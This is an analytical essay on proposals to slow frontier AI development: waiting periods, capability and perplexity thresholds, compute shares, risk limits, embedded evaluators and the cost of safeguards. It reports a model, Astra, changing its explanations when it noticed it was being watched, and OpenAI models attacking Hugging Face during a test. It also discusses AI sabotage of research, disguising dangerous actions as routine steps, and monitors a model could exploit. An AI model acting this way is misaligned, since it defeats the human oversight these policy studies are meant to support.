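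This preference makes sense given the incentives. A cap on computing holds back careful and careless developers alike. Under Amodei's rule, the first developer to meet the requirements can proceed while its rivals wait, so accepting the safety tax early helps a developer get ahead. The rule works only if the agency can tell good safeguards from bad ones, and a developer that fears falling behind will press for requirements that are easy to meet.

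Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that comply would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. The agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

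By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day version, the developer loses the equivalent of six to nine days' work if the new model would speed up research by 10 per cent, and 60 to 90 days if it would double the pace.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) objects that such a wait is a large share of any American developer's lead. But each developer's wait would begin when its own model was ready, so a company three months ahead of an American rival would stay about three months ahead. If it waited alone, that lead would shrink. Even with a shared wait, it could lose ground to foreign developers.

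The wait would also limit how many times a year AI could help build its own successor. Suppose that every new model doubles the pace of research and that training takes no time at all:

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Most rounds of improvement in a year | Research speed after a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | Tens of millions of times the starting pace |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
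| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |
| Nine months | 1 | Twice |

The table shows how much the wait alone would restrain a developer. Actual progress would be much slower, because training takes weeks or months and a new model may not double the pace. A 90-day wait would rule out a sudden explosion within weeks, but not a very large acceleration within a year. This supports the complaint of Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, that the proposed waits are "too fast". *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes his warning that the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

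According to Freedom Bunker, METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI doing AI research. During the wait, developers would lose only the newest model's contribution, because they could keep using older models.

A developer could also evade the rule by improving its models in steps so small that none counts as "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the best one already cleared for research, not with the one just before it.

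Anthropic could lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and has already held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers some economic theory on adjustable limits. It studies a cap on the rate of progress in a model where developers learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up is riskier because developers can't undo it.

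### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their own limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would therefore limit how much smarter than people AI systems may become, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

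They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If it gave each a one-in-five chance, its perplexity would be 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

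A perplexity threshold would be hard to enforce because companies divide text into different units and can test on different passages. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore comply with the threshold while making its model more capable by teaching it to reason better. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, and has decided to publish its own perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity. But the figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

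OpenAI would focus the first threshold on monitorability, meaning whether people can still oversee what a model is doing. Its experience with Astra shows why this needs a separate test. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes on one benchmark was 3.4 per cent, down from 18.8 per cent for its predecessor. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor, and it began to recognise when researchers were watching and to change its explanations, which a regulator looking only at the benchmark would have missed.

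Altman and Brockman want standards that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and they complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). If companies had to agree on the limits themselves, they would also run into antitrust law. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, which a regulator could use under his plan.

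### Four ways to pace development at home

Lifland and colleagues offer the US government four options and recommend starting with the easiest to enforce, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. During the pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so an auditor would only need to look for computing power used for anything else.

The next option is to require the two minimum shares of computing described earlier, one for serving customers and one for safety research. Auditors could not easily tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues suggest instead requiring companies to publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to advance capabilities would then reveal its discoveries to competitors.

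Instead of the shares, companies could wait at least nine months after they finish training a model before using it for AI research. This wait would be like Amodei's but three to four and a half times as long. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own.

Their preferred option, if officials could carry it out competently, is a limit on total risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might, for example, require it to stay below a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company could then choose the cheapest way to become safer. It might join its rivals in using safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower every company's assessed risk.

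The example shows how difficult such a limit would be to defend in public. At 1 per cent a month, the risk over a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* predicts that AI companies will impose a 10 or 20 per cent annual risk of AI takeover, and argues that no regulator who believed the risk was that high would accept it. If companies are still allowed to proceed, the assessors have probably underestimated the danger. A strict numerical limit on risk may then give assessors and companies a reason to agree on a lower estimate.

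People also disagree about whether the government could impose any of this now. Lifland and colleagues think it could, with little preparation, but one reader of the AI Futures Project blog replies that no existing law allows it. Recent events partly support both sides. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The episode shows that officials can interrupt access to a model, but not that they can stop its training or sustain a slowdown for months.

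The main proposals compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who verifies | What a developer gains by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional agreement | Companies that sign | Inspectors acceptable to all of them | A head start until the others notice |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | American frontier developers | Embedded evaluators or a regulator | Early use of its best research model |
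| Amodei's capability thresholds | Developers whose safeguards lag behind | A government agency | A more capable model without the safeguards |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that adopt the standard | Not specified | Potentially a large lead, with no stated penalty |
| Minimum shares of computing | American frontier developers | Auditors with access to computing records | More computing for capability research |
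| Nine-month-old research models | American frontier developers | Auditors who can see which models do research | Up to nine months' use of a better model |
| Limit on total risk | Developers with the riskiest models | Independent assessors | Whatever a flattering assessment permits |

Any penalty has to outweigh the last column. California's current maximum of $1 million per violation would not come close.

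Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a self-regulatory body as another enforcer, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency, but its members would be the companies it had to discipline. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a new expert agency whose powers also cover competition and data protection.

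### Would a ban be simpler?

Supporters of a ban think these designs concede too much. Common Dreams reports that Senator Sanders, whose bill with Representative Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They think companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

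This is a serious problem for capability thresholds and risk limits, which depend on that judgement. It applies less to a fixed wait or a minimum share of computing, because an inspector can count days and processors without knowing how dangerous a model is. A permanent ban doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because it also needs a line between permitted and forbidden AI. But regulators could draw that line far below the point of danger, whereas a pacing law lets developers approach that point and relies on a test to stop them in time. With a line that low, the ban would also forbid safe systems that would have been useful.

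### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Other critics fear that the law would protect Anthropic more than the public. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Mark Zuckerberg has said that developers should police themselves without a "cartel". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, thinks many of the AI companies' safety concerns are genuine but sees a conflict of interest, because cheaper rivals threaten both Anthropic and OpenAI.

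Amodei says that his proposals are aimed at frontier companies, but a critic quoted by Hot Air claims that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations. The critic puts current frontier models at about 10²⁷, so if the claim is right, the law would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing that frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A low threshold could burden small competitors that pose little danger, but it would also make it harder for companies to avoid the law by training more efficiently.

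Hot Air also argues that the organisations qualified to act as evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It offers little evidence that these ties have influenced an evaluation, and METR has published findings that were awkward for the company. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for money or future access has a reason to be lenient. The government could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators itself, charging companies a common fee to pay them, and rotating the evaluators' staff among the companies they assess.

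Charlie Bullock of LawAI proposes testing Anthropic's sincerity by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking the company to support or oppose it in public. He predicts that Anthropic would oppose it. Amodei has promised to make passing as many of his principles as possible one of his top priorities, so lobbying records should eventually show whether Bullock's prediction or Amodei's promise holds.

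### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

An evaluator who works inside a company can check facts that a visitor would miss, such as which model is running an experiment at night. In September Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

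Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR has published results from inside the company. Those results are directly relevant to a speed limit, although Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. OpenAI's best-documented step is the pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in its internal systems.

thezvi concludes that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access. He attributes this partly to trade secrets, which even a company with no safety failures to hide has good reason to protect. A real employee can often see such secrets but can't publish them, and would lose a job for leaking them. An evaluator who might work for a rival next year is a greater risk.

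For many purposes, evaluators would not need to publish their evidence. To enforce a waiting period, rivals need to know only whether a company used a particular model for research before a set date. An evaluator with full access to the records could answer yes or no without revealing how the model works. The public would have to trust the evaluator, but rivals that suspected a false answer could ask a different organisation for a second one. Estimating the total risk a company poses would be much harder this way, because other experts would need to see the reasoning.

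### Making safety cheaper

Better safety methods, such as the cheaper classifiers that Anthropic built, lower the cost of safety, so developers gain less by cheating. Adopting these methods doesn't require a treaty or a law. Developers can also limit costs by using their most expensive safeguards only where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Suppose that a safeguard makes an action cost 100 times as much, because several highly reliable systems and a human expert have to check it. If a developer used it for every action, its running costs would rise a hundredfold. If only one action in 1,000 needs it, the average cost is

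0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

times the original, an increase of about 10 per cent. Work on training or deploying frontier models is an obvious candidate, since an AI system that sabotaged it could corrupt every later model. A business could also redesign its processes to confine the danger to a few steps, much as a company lets only a few trusted employees make payments from its bank account.

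The saving depends on knowing which actions are dangerous. Suppose the system that sorts them catches every dangerous action but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. About 1.1 per cent of all actions then receive the expensive treatment, and total costs rise by 109 per cent instead of 10. The developer could reduce these false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more dangerous actions. Missing a tenth of them leaves a tenth of the original risk, however good the safeguard is.

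If nobody can tell which actions are dangerous, the developer has to choose at random which ones to treat. To cover 90 per cent of the danger, it must treat 90 per cent of all actions, which makes running the system about 90 times as expensive. An AI system that wanted to cause harm could also make a dangerous action look routine or split it into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a simple sorting system might well have classed that test as low-risk.

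Concentrating the safeguards therefore suits dangers people already understand, such as access to model weights or laboratory equipment, but protects much less against a new kind of failure.

### Whom the safety budget has to satisfy

A larger safety budget doesn't always buy more safety, but Redwood Research argues that it does when the people who set the budget want to reduce the danger and can judge what works. They will choose the measures that remove the most risk for the money, so both cheaper methods and bigger budgets help. These conditions could hold at a cautious company that hurries only because a reckless rival is close behind, or at one whose safety researchers can threaten to leave.

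A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees aims instead to satisfy them. Suppose it will give up 5 per cent of its research speed for safety. It could restrict how its models run internally, which would halve the chance of a disaster, or run a long series of published tests, which would reduce that chance by a tenth. Outsiders can read the tests but can't inspect the internal systems, so the company may choose the tests. If legislators then double the 5 per cent, the company may respond by running twice as many tests.

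Regulation can make this worse because officials have to choose the required measures in advance and favour those they can check from outside. Lobbyists may then weaken the measures that would cost companies most. Redwood Research therefore suggests campaigning for particular actions that are both effective and politically feasible, instead of asking companies to spend more on safety in general.

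It also favours methods that still work even if the company using them makes only a half-hearted effort. One is AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be trying to cause harm. Control is much easier to check than a claim that the model has good intentions, because an evaluator can stage attacks and count how often the monitors stop them. But one reader of Redwood's article warns that many monitors have security flaws, which a model with strong hacking skills could exploit.
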